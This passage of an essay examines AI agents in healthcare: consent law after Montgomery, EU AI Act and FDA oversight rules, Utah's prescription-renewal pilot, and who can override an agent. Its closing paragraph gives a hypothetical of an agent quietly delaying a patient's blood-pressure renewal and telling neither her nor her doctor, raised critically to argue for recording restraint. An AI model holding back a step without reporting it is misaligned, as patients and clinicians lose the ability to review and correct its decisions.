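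The law on consent already rejects some of what McDougall feared. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and faced a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, partly because she thought that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean, and that this was not in their interest. The baby was born with severe disabilities. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would.

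The second half of that test could become harder for doctors to meet once agents keep profiles of what patients care about. If a patient's record shows that she puts independence first, her doctor would struggle to claim ignorance that a small risk of losing it would matter to her. A list of treatments ranked by survival would not meet the court's standard by itself.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices.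 The person overseeing such a device will usually be a professional, so the Act's oversight rules alone do not give the patient a way to stop it.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software. Among other conditions, the software must advise a health professional and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Software that advises patients directly or analyses medical images does not qualify. Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) reports that recent FDA guidance covers decision support and the monitoring of AI devices over their lifetime, but that the agency still judges a product mainly at authorisation, before most clinics have used it.

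Both legal systems rely on a professional who can check the agent. The Digital Medicine Society warns that "human in the loop" describes a person's place in a workflow and does not guarantee oversight. Clinicians also need the time, information and authority to overrule the system, and in many places they lack at least one of these. The problem grows when an agent proposes a diagnosis, then tests, then a plan, because an early error can affect all three while they still look consistent with one another. American physicians are still legally responsible for the result.

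At least one government has let an agent go further. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an agent from Doctronic could renew some prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excluded some higher-risk drugs, and physicians were to check an initial batch of renewals in each drug class before the agent handled that class alone. Renewals are a sensible place to start because a doctor has already chosen the drug. But a renewal is also a chance for someone to notice that the patient no longer needs the drug or would rather stop taking it.

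### Who can override, and how does a patient object?

Different parties can hold different powers to overrule an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* separates the mandate, which is the authority to act for someone, from ownership, which includes the power to shut the agent down. A patient could hold the mandate while a software company owns the agent. If she withdraws the mandate, the agent must stop acting for her, though it keeps running for others. If the company shuts it down, she loses its help even if she still wants it, so somebody should be ready to take over her reminders and renewals.

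Different disputes also need different people to settle them. One workable division follows from the distinction between facts, weights and authority:

| What is in dispute | Who has the last word | What the agent records | How the patient can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a treatment will probably do | The responsible clinician | The forecast, its source and any change a person made | She asks for the evidence, another test or a second opinion. |
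| How much a goal counts | The patient, if she has capacity | Her answer, its date and what she knew at the time | She changes her answer and sees the new ranking. |
| Which treatments are on offer | The clinician or hospital, under published rules | The rule that excluded a treatment | She appeals to someone who took no part in the decision. |
| What the agent did | The patient or clinician, who can each stop it | Who authorised the step and whether anyone can undo it | She has it undone, or complains to a named person. |

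A patient who doubts her doctor's forecast can't make the doctor change it, but she still has the final say on whether to accept the treatment the doctor recommends based on it.

She needs reasons she can assess if she is to contest a recommendation. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* argues that when a system's output has to meet a standard, the people who use it should be able to understand why it does. She has to see both the forecast and the weight behind the ranking, so that she can dispute either. A list of the variables that most affected the ranking would not explain why it meets the standard.

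Logs usually list what a system did, but an agent that can hold back also needs to record what it chose not to do. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* calls this traceable restraint. In the example of the woman with the blood pressure tablets, the agent may be right to delay the renewal because her readings were low. But if it tells neither her nor her doctor, nobody will reconsider the dose, and she may not learn of the delay until her tablets run out.
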